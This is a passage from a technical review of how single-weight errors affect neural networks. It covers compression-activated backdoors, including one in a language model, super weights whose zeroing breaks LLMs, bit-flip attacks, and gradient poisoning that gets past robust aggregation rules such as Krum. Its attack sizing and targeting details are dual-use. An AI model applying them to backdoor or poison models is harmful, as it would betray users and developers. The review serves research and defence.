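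That is far better than the previous section's astronomical bounds for deep networks would suggest, partly because there are no activation functions. Evans and Tanner could therefore multiply all the later weight matrices together and take the norm of the product, which accounts for cancellations. This gives no guarantee in a ReLU network, because a unit that switches off can remove a cancellation.

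### Backdoors that compression switches on

Engineers often compress a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. They can round its weights, set the smallest ones to zero (pruning) or replace a weight matrix with one of lower rank. Each method changes the weights, and an attacker can exploit this by training a network with a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, that stays dormant until the user compresses the network.

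Evans and Tanner trained networks to classify images correctly at full size but, once compressed, to give the attacker's answer for any image containing a small white square. They added the square to 20% of the training images and changed the training objective to reward both behaviours, so the attack requires control of the training procedure as well as the data. In ResNet18, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the full network gave the attacker's answer for 10% of images with the square, about the rate expected by chance. Compressing the final layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised this to 98% and lowered accuracy on normal images only from 93.7% to 93.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reducing the rank from 200 to 190 raised the attack's success rate from under 1% to 99%.

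The theory explains when this happens. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ, an input direction v and an output direction u. Low-rank compression keeps the k strongest patterns and discards the rest. If the final layer receives the input z, the margin between the correct class and the runner-up falls by:

```
s_k = sum over discarded patterns i of
      σ_i × (u_i for the correct class − u_i for the runner-up) × (v_i · z)
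```

The prediction flips if s_k exceeds the margin. For a normal image with a margin of 19.24, reducing the rank to anything from 9 to 6 lowered the margin by between 4.34 and 6.00, so the prediction stayed the same. For an image with the trigger, the margin was 8.21 and fell by at least 15, so the prediction flipped. The drop was larger because training had put much of the backdoor's signal in the discarded patterns.

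The formula implies that compression to rank k reduces an input's margin by at most √2 × ‖z‖2 times the strength of the strongest discarded pattern. If this bound is smaller than the margin, compression cannot change the answer for that input, whatever the attacker did in training.

Pruning changes many layers, so Evans and Tanner used Theorem 4.1. They tested one input to a ResNet18 whose backdoor responds to pruning. With a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L_θ of 564, the weights had to change by at least 0.0032 to flip the prediction. Removing the smallest 10% of weights changed them by 0.0020, too little to cause a flip. The prediction flipped after removing the smallest 17%, a change of 0.0914, which is about 29 times the guaranteed minimum.

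Evans and Tanner describe the result as a provable threshold for this input under their assumptions. They estimated L_θ from the network's slopes at its current weights, so the proof requires the substantial assumption that this estimate also holds for the weights between the original and the pruned network.

They also tried both methods on Phi-2, a language model whose weight matrices have a rank of up to 2,560. Since its later layers are not invertible, they replaced Theorem 3.1 with a first-order approximation. It suggested that Phi-2 could go down to a rank of about 1,900 without changing its output on the samples they used. The Lipschitz bound was more cautious and stopped at about 2,100. They recommend the approximation as a way to analyse sensitivity, not as a certificate, and another of their experiments shows why. In a version of Phi-2 with a backdoor, compressing one matrix in every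 block to rank 2,000 raised the attack's success from 14% to 99.5%. A user who trusted the figure of 1,900 for that model would have activated the backdoor. (Such a user might at least have noticed that accuracy on normal questions fell from 87.5% to 55%.)

Each of these thresholds applies to a particular input. Someone who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot calculate the margin on images that contain it, and a safe result on normal images does not show what the threshold is for those images.

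### Certified regions around the weights

Researchers had already looked for safe regions in weight space before Evans and Tanner. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) allowed every weight in a layer to change by up to ε and looked for the largest ε that could not alter a prediction. They enclosed each ReLU between two straight lines, which let them bound each class's score between two linear functions, one always below the true score and one always above it. If the lower bound for the correct class is greater than the upper bound for every other class, ε is safe. They repeated this test with larger or smaller values of ε to find the largest that passed. Tsai and colleagues later used the forward bound described above to derive margin guarantees for similar changes.

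Weng and colleagues compared their certificates with an attack that alters one layer to misclassify chosen images while leaving others alone. These are the results for a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits:

| Layer | Certified safe change per weight | Largest change to a weight in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

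The certificate and the attack's figure differ by a factor of 9 in the last layer and 21,000 three layers earlier. Weng and colleagues concluded that earlier layers are more vulnerable, since the attack also needed smaller changes there. But the attack's figures fall by less than half, and most of the drop in the certificates probably comes from the straight-line approximation, which gets looser with every layer it passes through. The attack also had to do more than change the prediction for one image, so the true threshold may be well below its figures.

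These certificates are valid for an error in a single weight but far too strict, because they allow for the whole layer changing at once. In the final layer, when every weight may change, the largest change per weight that can be safe is γ/(2‖z‖1). If only one weight changes and the layer has 512 equal inputs, that weight could safely change by 1,024 times this limit.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a newer method that gives each weight an interval containing every value training could produce if up to k training examples were different. The method then passes a test input through the network, with the intervals in place of the weights, to bound the loss. Together, the intervals form a box containing every set of weights that training could reach with those changes, so this kind of certificate is directly relevant to poisoning.

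### Checking every bit

If a network is small, it is possible to determine exactly whether a change in one weight at a time can flip a prediction. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that store each weight as a whole number of 4 or 8 bits. An attacker who can disturb the computer's memory may flip one of those bits, which can turn a stored 85 into −43. Their tool, BFAVerifier, first calculates a range wide enough to contain the output under all possible flips in one weight or bias. If that range is too wide to rule out a changed prediction, the tool translates the question into an exact optimisation problem. For ReLU networks, given enough time, it either proves that no such flip changes the prediction or finds one that does.

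The tool settled all 2,160 cases for digit classifiers with roughly 8,000 to 52,000 parameters. For two ReLU networks with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, 34 and 54 cases out of 360 exceeded the one-hour limit. Zhang and colleagues also tried networks with up to 6 million parameters (ResNet18 has about 11 million), but for these they checked only a random sample of the parameters and used only the tool's first, conservative stage.

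In a network with five hidden layers of 50 units, the first stage cleared about 99.9% of the parameters as harmless, on average. Yet for each of the 20 images tested, the exact stage found a single bit whose flip changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks on ten safety properties, keeping the 55 network-property pairs for which they could prove that the intact network had the property. They tested each pair with up to one, two or four flipped bits in one parameter, which made 165 cases. The tool found a damaging flip in 133 cases, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on 18.

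They left the study of errors in two or more weights to future work. A network with 52,000 parameters has more than a billion pairs, too many to check one by one.

When many weights can vary continuously, deciding whether any permitted choice of weights leads to an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete, as Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Neither narrowing the limits on the weights nor removing the activation functions makes the problem easier in general. It is hard because uncertain weights multiply activations that errors in earlier weights have already made uncertain. The solvers behind tools like BFAVerifier work with linear constraints, and Wurm showed that the problem cannot be translated into that form at a manageable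 size unless ∃ℝ equals NP, which may well be smaller than ∃ℝ.

Adding noise to the weights does not remove the hard cases either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) studies networks whose weights receive small random changes before verification. According to Wurm, the paper proves that no exact verifier can be fast on average over these changes unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

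Wurm's proof relies on the network using some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. The complexity of the problem with just one uncertain weight is unknown. That open question doesn't affect bit flips in one stored weight, because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values and a solver can treat each as a constant.

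## How sensitive are trained networks to single weights in practice?

The worst-case bounds cover networks that training rarely produces. In experiments on trained networks, an error in a randomly chosen weight usually does little harm. But setting one particular weight to zero makes some language models stop producing sensible text.

### Averages instead of maximums

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, looked for a less pessimistic estimate. They replaced the largest weight in each layer with the average absolute weight. They also stopped asking about the worst failure and took the average error over all inputs and all sets of crashed units of a given size. With one hidden layer, this average stays within the user's tolerance as long as:

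```
number of crashed units ≤ (ε − ε′) / (C × average absolute weight into the output)
```

As before, ε − ε′ is the extra error the network can tolerate. C is the largest value a unit can output, which is 1 for the sigmoid. The network in the earlier example could tolerate 0.05 of extra error and could lose any five units. If its average output weight is 0.002, it can lose 25 randomly chosen units and still meet the target on average.

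For deeper networks, they multiplied the layers' average weights together. Their Theorem 2 presents the result as an upper bound, but the true error can exceed it when units with large incoming weights also have large outgoing weights. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units. The first has two incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and all the second unit's weights are zero. The layer's incoming weights average 0.5, and so do its outgoing weights. If a unit in the previous layer outputs 1 and then crashes, the formula gives a bound of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The true error is 1, because the first unit's weights pass on the full change.

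El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their estimates by crashing every combination of units in small networks. In random ReLU networks with four layers of four units, they found the most damaging crashes for each input. The resulting error on the worst input was typically about a hundred times the average over inputs. They also trained networks with 48 hidden units to read handwritten digits and tried every set of up to five crashes on 60,000 images, which took about 10¹¹ runs and two months of computing. The average-weight estimate was safely above the measured error, and the gap was wider for networks trained with dropout.

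### When many small units make failures harmless

In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared two extreme designs to show when random failures do little damage. Suppose two networks each have 500 units that each output 1. One network averages all 500 units and the other copies a single unit, so both answer 1. If every unit crashes independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, both answers fall by 0.001 on average. In the averaging network, each crash lowers the answer by only 0.002, and the standard deviation of the error is about 0.0014. The copying network usually has no error, but one time in a thousand its answer drops to 0, so its standard deviation is about 0.032.

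Their Theorem 1 covers networks that resemble the averaging design. It uses the first-order calculation described earlier and assumes that crashes are independent, with a probability of no more than about 1 in 1,000, and that layers have at least about 100 units. It also assumes that widening a layer gives a finer-grained version of the same network. Each unit's influence on the output then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width of the layer, and so does the variance of the error.

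The variance did fall as 1/n in networks trained on handwritten digits, with extra training terms that kept neighbouring units similar. The theory also predicted the right size of error for VGG16, a much larger image classifier. In another test on digits, the method required 500 hidden units and 20 copies of the network, with the median of their outputs as the answer. This kept the chance of faults raising the loss by more than 0.009 below 1 in 100,000.

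These guarantees hold only if faults occur at random. The 20 copies must fail independently, so they give no protection if poisoning has put the same wrong weight in all of them. An attacker can also look for a single unit or weight that the whole output depends on, if the network has one.

### Weights that a language model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found single weights that can greatly affect the output of language models with billions of weights. They set one such weight in Llama-7B to zero and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing. When they instead kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger than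 it, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

They called these critical parameters super weights. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions, mostly with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

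| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights together, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and about 4,400 in OLMo-7B. These figures do not show the effect of either weight alone. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight was enough to cause a large rise. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy on ARC-Easy because the test only requires a model to rank a few given answers, and a model may still be able to do this when it can no longer write coherent text.

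Yu and colleagues had located super weights from a single prompt. To check whether the positions depend on the text, Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in its activations. Nine weights did so in every passage, the next most frequent did so in 63%, and only 58 did so at least once. The nine therefore depend on the trained model and not on the text, so anyone who has the model can find them before seeing its inputs. The zeroing test on OLMo-1B covered only two weights, however, so not all nine are known to be super weights.

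Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models for which they had no published super-weight positions: three versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, one of Qwen2.5 and one of Gemma 2. In each, they zeroed the two largest weights in the type of matrix where super weights occur, with no measurable effect on perplexity or accuracy. They concluded that the super-weight effect is not universal. But they chose these weights by magnitude, not by activation spikes, so the models may still have super weights elsewhere.

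### How one weight can matter so much

The feed-forward part of each transformer block expands a token's list of activations, then compresses it with a matrix called the down projection. All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in down projections, mostly in early blocks. A super weight is large, and it multiplies an incoming activation that is far larger than the others. Their product dominates the receiving unit's sum and creates an extreme value, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation.

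A transformer adds each block's output to a running total, so the extreme value passes through all the later blocks at nearly the same size. It appears in the same place whatever the prompt, typically at the first token. In the sensitivity formula for a single weight, S is proportional to |y|, the activation that the weight multiplies. For a super weight, |y| is exceptionally large, and the running total carries the error forward without shrinking it.

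To explain extreme activations, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, approximated the relevant parts of a model by a single matrix. They found that a token's activations become extreme when they point in the direction this matrix stretches most. The signal at these tokens points in that direction, which an ordinary error rarely does.

Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B reduced the super activation by 75%. To test whether this reduction explained the model's loss of accuracy, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the activation at the point where it first appears. Restoring it raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The super weight must also act in other ways, probably through its effect on other tokens.

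Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight made "the" about twice as likely and commas about ten times as likely.

### Errors in single bits

Memory faults can flip one of the bits that store a weight, so engineers measure how well models withstand them. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the three models, errors in weights lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on the task, with the largest drop in writing computer code. A wrong weight affects every word the model generates while the error lasts, so it does more harm to long answers than a momentary error in an activation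 does.

An average loss of one point could mean that every flip does slight damage, or that one flip in fifty reduces the model to guessing. The size of the error depends heavily on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets a number's scale, turns 0.01 into about 655. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in activations, errors in that bit caused far more damage than errors in any other. Models that stored their numbers as integers, which have no exponent, recovered best.

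Storing weights as integers does not remove the danger. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes tests that randomly flipped about one bit in 3,300 in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer weights. The model collapsed in some trials. When the researchers replayed the flips one at a time, they found some that could cause a collapse on their own.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which can keep a weight error from affecting the output. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, one such model lost less accuracy from weight errors than a smaller model of the same family that used all its weights, because many errors fell in experts that were not in use. But *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in many publicly available models.

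A sensitive bit can also remain sensitive when developers reuse a model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) took damaging bits found in language models and flipped the same bits in image-and-text systems built on those models. Accuracy fell by at least half in the systems tested.

### Which quantity predicts a critical weight?

Magnitude is the easiest property of a weight to check, and engineers often use it to decide which weights to prune. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this measure of importance on three image classifiers in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, which uses "neurons" to mean single weights. They ranked the weights by magnitude and again by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared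 with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. The ranking by accuracy loss is unreliable for large networks, where removing one weight hardly changes accuracy.

They also zeroed whole bands of weights and retrained the rest. In the two larger classifiers, removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights did lasting damage, while retraining restored nearly all the accuracy after other bands in the top tenth were removed. Magnitude therefore helps identify which groups of weights matter, but it is not a reliable way to find a single critical weight. In Llama-7B, for example, the super weight mattered far more than larger weights did.

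The gradient is another possible predictor. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, combined it with magnitude:

```
score = −(weight × gradient component)
```

The score estimates how a small proportional change in a weight affects the loss. If the weight rises by 1%, the loss changes by about −0.01 times the score. Removing the weight is a change of −100%, so by a straight-line estimate the loss would rise by the full score.

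Datta and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring weights in three language models. In a model with 3 billion weights, removing about 1,500 of them brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number chosen by magnitude or gradient alone did less harm. The highest-scoring weights were mostly in the last layers, whereas super weights are mostly in early ones, so the two methods seem to find different weak points. Datta and colleagues removed the weights in large groups, so their results do not show that any single weight is critical.

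In their data, the straight-line estimate failed for weights with strongly negative scores. It predicted that removing these weights would lower the loss, but removing them made the models collapse too. Only the size of the score was informative. The sign was unreliable because removing a weight is too large a change for a straight-line estimate, and because interactions matter when thousands of weights change together.

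Activation spikes have the best record for finding individual critical weights. A spike indicates that a large weight is multiplying a large activation, which the size of either alone cannot show. In the replication, positions chosen from spikes led to collapse in all five models tested, while positions chosen by magnitude had no effect in the other five. But the two methods were tested on different models, and none of these studies compares magnitude, activation spikes and gradients on the same single weights.

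For a small error in a weight, a first-order calculation directly gives the change in the output if it uses the output's slope with respect to that weight for individual inputs, or the average size of that slope over many inputs. Using the signed slope of the loss, averaged over the training data, can miss a critical weight because that average can be almost zero.

### Removing a weight and shifting it

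Most of these experiments set weights to zero. Zeroing a weight w introduces an error of δ = −w, so the weight's value determines the size and direction of the error. A poisoned gradient can push a weight in either direction, by an amount that does not depend on its current value.

A zeroing test can therefore miss a sensitive weight. If the weight w in the small network were already zero, setting it to zero would change nothing. Raising it to 0.1 would still raise score A by 0.2 for the input (1, 2), because the sensitivity factor depends on the activation the weight multiplies, not on the weight itself.

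The test can also exaggerate the danger of a small shift, or of one in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that a moderate increase did no harm. At the best setting, Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 70.5%. That gain may be due to chance, because they chose the setting for its high accuracy, but the result still contrasts clearly with the harm caused by removal.

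Even so, the output can be very sensitive to small shifts in super weights, because these weights multiply such large activations. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the activations multiplied by outlier weights are about a thousand times the typical size. An error of 0.001 in such a weight changes a unit's weighted sum about as much as an error of 1 in an ordinary weight leading to the same unit.

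Chen and colleagues found that adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. When they instead divided the weights by a fixed number, accuracy fell by 79 and 3 points respectively. Division changes large weights more than small ones, so the additive test is the fairer measure of sensitivity, though both tests change many weights at once.

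Subramanian and colleagues found that training can do similar damage. They selected between 100 and 8,192 highly ranked positions in OLMo-1B and trained only those. These weights changed by about 8% on average and by 31% at most, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, but they ran this comparison only once.

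A moderate change to one weight can be equally destructive. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models less accurate than random guessing on two tests, even though the altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer. A check only for abnormal weight values would miss such an error.

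## How large an error can a poisoned gradient put into one weight?

The tests of super weights changed weights directly in a finished model, but a poisoner has to change them through training, one update at a time. The aggregation rule determines how much of a false gradient reaches the combined gradient, and the optimiser (the formula that turns the combined gradient into new weights) determines how far a weight moves. In plain gradient descent, if poisoning changes one component of the combined gradient by P, the error in the corresponding weight is δ = −ηP, where η is the learning rate.

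Averaging the gradients sets no limit on P. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that averaging a random subset of them does not help either, because the attacker in their model also knows the server's random choices.

### Rules that compare whole gradients

The 2018 attack targeted rules that select gradients lying close together. One such rule is Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017. It scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other gradients. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring gradients.

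The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted gradients. It may not be one of them, and it is awkward to compute exactly, so El Mhamdi and colleagues used the medoid, which is the submitted gradient with the smallest total distance to the others.

They also tested a rule called Brute, which examines every possible group of n − f gradients, picks the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. Brute needs only an honest majority, but it is far too slow when there are many workers. With n = 57 workers, f = 27 of them Byzantine, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, so a server checking a billion per second would need more than five months for one update.

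Researchers had proved that training with Krum converges, meaning it approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but such a point can still be a bad model. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault call this guarantee weak Byzantine resilience. Their proof requires the true gradient to be long compared with the noise in one worker's estimate. With 57 workers and 27 attackers, their formula requires it to be about 209 times as long, which is unlikely when gradients are computed from small batches.

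### Where the factor √d comes from

Suppose each component of an honest gradient has independent noise with standard deviation s. Two honest gradients both contain noise, so their squared distance is about 2ds². The attacker submits the average of the honest gradients with P added to one component. Averaging removes most of the noise, which leaves more room for the push:

```
squared distance between two honest gradients:              2 × d × s²
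squared distance from the false gradient to an honest one:  d × s² + P²
```

A poisoned gradient can put an error P of up to √d × s into one weight and still be as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other, where d is the number of weights and s is the noise in one component. That limit is about 283 times s for a network with 80,000 weights, and 1,000 times s for one with a million.

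Under Krum, several attackers can push further by all sending the same false gradient. If n = 2f + 3, each score covers f + 1 neighbours. For a false gradient, f − 1 of these are identical copies at distance zero, so only two distances count. An honest gradient has f + 1 distances to add up. The false gradient wins if:

```
2 × (d × s² + P²) < (f + 1) × 2 × d × s²      which means      P < √f × √d × s
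```

With 27 attackers and 80,000 weights, P can reach about 1,470 times s. For the medoid, the factor that depends on the number of attackers, f, grows in proportion to f instead of √f. El Mhamdi and colleagues derive the same growth rates in their appendix and describe their estimates as approximate. Brute has no factor that grows with f. When n = 2f + 1, the false gradients must share a group with at least one honest gradient, which keeps P below about √d × s, and averaging the group reduces it slightly.

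The attacker may not need to see the honest gradients, because with enough data of its own it can estimate their average. The 2019 paper argues that finding the largest acceptable push takes a lot of computation, around 10²⁰ operations per update for a billion weights and 100 workers. That figure assumes a precision of one part in a billion. An attacker could instead try one value of P, check whether the rule would accept it, and halve the remaining range each time. Ten trials would locate the limit to within about 0.1% of the starting range and take roughly ten times as much computation as running Krum once.

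### The experiments of 2018

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers. They use "epoch" for one round in which the workers send gradients and the server updates the model.

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (colour images) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 80,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Initial learning rate | 1 | 0.1 |
| Workers for Krum and the medoid | 30 honest, 27 Byzantine | 21 honest, 18 Byzantine |
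| Images per gradient | 83 | 128 |
| Duration of the attack | first 50 epochs | all 1,000 epochs |
| Result with Krum | no recovery by epoch 1,000 | accuracy 33% lower |
| Result with the medoid | no recovery by epoch 1,000 | no useful model |
| Result with Brute | escaped the damage | accuracy preserved |

On MNIST, 50 poisoned updates did damage that 950 later honest updates could not undo. The next section covers how an error survives so much honest training.

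Brute's tests were easier, so its success does not show that it is a better rule. It ran with only 6 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, and each gradient came from 256 images, which reduces the noise. By the estimates above, the attacker could push a component about 11 times as far under Krum as under Brute on MNIST, and about 7 times as far on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, raising the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 made every rule fail, including Brute. In a milder attack on MNIST, with 9 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones, Krum and the medoid still failed at a rate of 1. They withstood the attack at 0.2, but training was slower than necessary. This fits the formula δ = −ηP, since cutting the rate to one-fifth cuts each error to one-fifth. However, the published results give only accuracies, so they do not directly test the predicted size of P.

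Measuring distance by the largest difference in any component (the ℓ∞ norm) removes the factor √d, but it lets the attacker shift every component at once by about the largest difference between honest gradients in any component. In the MNIST test of this version, no rule recovered from a 50-epoch attack.

### How Bulyan limits each component

Bulyan, the defence that El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed, works in two stages. First, the server uses a rule such as Krum to pick a gradient, sets it aside and repeats this on the rest until it has picked n − 2f gradients. Then, for each component, it finds the median of the picked gradients' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

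Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f attackers. With that many, a majority of the gradients it chooses are honest, and it has at least three values to average. This requirement is hard to meet in small collaborations, such as the groups of hospitals in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), because tolerating even one attacker takes seven participants, compared with five for Krum.

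At most f of the chosen gradients are false, so the median in each component lies within the range of the honest values. At least n − 3f of the chosen values are honest, which is more than the number averaged, so no averaged value can be further from the median than the furthest honest value. The result therefore stays close to the range of honest values in that component, whatever the attackers send.

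El Mhamdi and colleagues state the limit as a multiple of σ/√d, where σ measures the noise in the whole gradient. If the noise is spread evenly, each component has noise s = σ/√d, so Bulyan's leeway is of the order of s. Krum's leeway is at least of the order of √d × s = σ. Bulyan therefore reduces the leeway by a factor of about √d, or 283 for the MNIST network. The paper's abstract gives the leeway as √d for Krum, in units of s, and 1/√d for Bulyan, in units of σ. Comparing the two figures without converting the units would wrongly suggest an improvement by a factor of d.

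The proof gets from σ to σ/√d by dividing the noise equally among the components, but the noise in real gradients is less even. If one component has a hundred times the usual noise, honest workers' values for it are spread a hundred times as widely, and Bulyan lets an attacker move it a hundred times as far as usual.

The noisiest gradient components may belong to the most sensitive weights. Like the sensitivity factor S, a weight's gradient component is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. Where that activation is very large, as it is for a super weight, honest gradients probably vary more too. An attacker could then put a larger error into the weights where an error of a given size does the most harm.

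### Medians and trimmed means

A server can also aggregate each gradient component separately, without first comparing whole gradients. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n submitted values for each weight. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Both methods require only that a majority of workers be honest.

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists guarantees that can be used to calculate how much leeway aggregation rules leave an attacker. Each guarantee limits the distance between a rule's output and the honest average to a multiple of the honest gradients' spread. The trimmed mean handles each component separately, so its guarantee also holds for a single component, using the spread in that component alone. The same is true of the coordinate-wise median, because the median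 and the geometric median are the same in one dimension.

Bareilles and colleagues proved comparable limits for Krum and Multi-Krum. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as the largest possible value of this ratio:

```
squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
average squared distance from the honest gradients to their average
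```

For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues reduced the best known upper bound on this coefficient from 6 to about 5.8 times (n − f)/(n − 2f). For Multi-Krum, which many engineers prefer, they gave the first proof that the coefficient is finite. These limits apply to the whole gradient, and the entire error can fall in one component. In the examples they use to show how badly the two rules can do, the gradients differ in only one component.

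The table compares the rules for the MNIST network with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers. The middle column gives estimates of how large an error a coordinated attack can cause in one component if the noise is even, independent and bell-shaped. The last column gives the proved limits, converted to the same units.

| Rule | Estimated push | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | unlimited | none |
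| Medoid | 470 s | not calculated |
| Krum | 380 s | 820 s |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 30 gradients | 110 s | 650 s |
| Bulyan with Krum | 1.1 s | of the order of s |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.4 s | 2.9 s |

If the noise per component is 0.001 and the learning rate is 1, Krum allows an error of about 0.38 in one weight after one update, while the coordinate-wise median allows about 0.0004.

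Bulyan does slightly worse on this measure than a plain median because its first stage can discard honest gradients and keep false ones. False gradients built from the honest average lie close to all the others, so Bulyan is likely to keep all nine among its 21. The attackers then supply 9 of 21 values instead of 9 of 39. The first stage is meant to reject gradients that look normal in every component but are far from the others overall. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that such gradients can escape coordinate-wise rules, and a later section covers these attacks.

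In 2019, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the median to screen gradients in *Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributed Learning*. Their method relies on the fact that the gradient of a smooth loss changes only gradually from one step to the next. For each component, the server measures how far the median has moved since the previous round. It accepts a worker's gradient only if every component's distance from the previous median is within a fixed multiple of that movement. It then averages the accepted gradients. An accepted gradient can therefore push a component only in proportion to the median's latest movement. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, and the work grows in proportion to n × d, as it does for averaging.

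Yang and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that the median's average squared error is no larger than the variance of one honest value, even if almost half the workers are Byzantine. This bound is too low. If 27 attackers send enormous values and 30 workers are honest, the median is the second-largest honest value, which for bell-shaped noise is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The method's requirement that every component pass is also a problem. Among 80,000 components, the median will have barely moved in some, and an honest gradient with ordinary noise will fail there unless the permitted multiple is huge.

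In experiments on MNIST, the method reached up to 85% accuracy, reportedly three times that of other median-based methods. A tight limit on each weight was evidently not enough for those other methods to learn well.

An intermediate option is to apply a whole-gradient rule to each layer separately. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025), versions of Krum, the medoid and Bulyan that worked this way outperformed the originals against an attack with false labels. These layerwise versions compared the directions of the gradients and, because direction ignores length, also clipped unusually long ones. The published comparison does not cover the single-component attack.

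For the single-component attack, splitting by layer replaces d with the number of weights in the layer. In the MNIST network, √d falls from 282 to 32 for the output layer, which has roughly 1,000 weights. √d hardly changes for the first layer, which contains almost all the weights.

### What clipping allows

Many training programs limit the gradient's ℓ2 norm to avoid sudden jumps. If the norm exceeds a threshold c, the program shrinks the whole gradient until its norm is c. *ZClip* (2025) gives an example with c = 1, in which a gradient of norm 1.2 shrinks to norm 1.

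A single component can make up almost all of the norm that clipping allows. Suppose an honest gradient has norm 1, spread evenly over 80,000 components of about 0.0035 each, and an attacker adds 100 to one of them. Clipping to c = 1 then divides every component by about 100, which leaves the poisoned one at almost 1 and the others at about 0.000035. This limits the error in the poisoned weight to about ηc, which is still 283 times that weight's ordinary step, while the other weights move only about a hundredth of their ordinary step.

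*AdaGC* (2025) proposes a separate threshold for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix), based on the recent size of that tensor's gradient. The method is meant for accidental spikes, which often affect only some tensors. With separate thresholds, an attack on one weight could no longer shrink the gradients of other tensors, but the poisoned component could still be as large as its own tensor's threshold.

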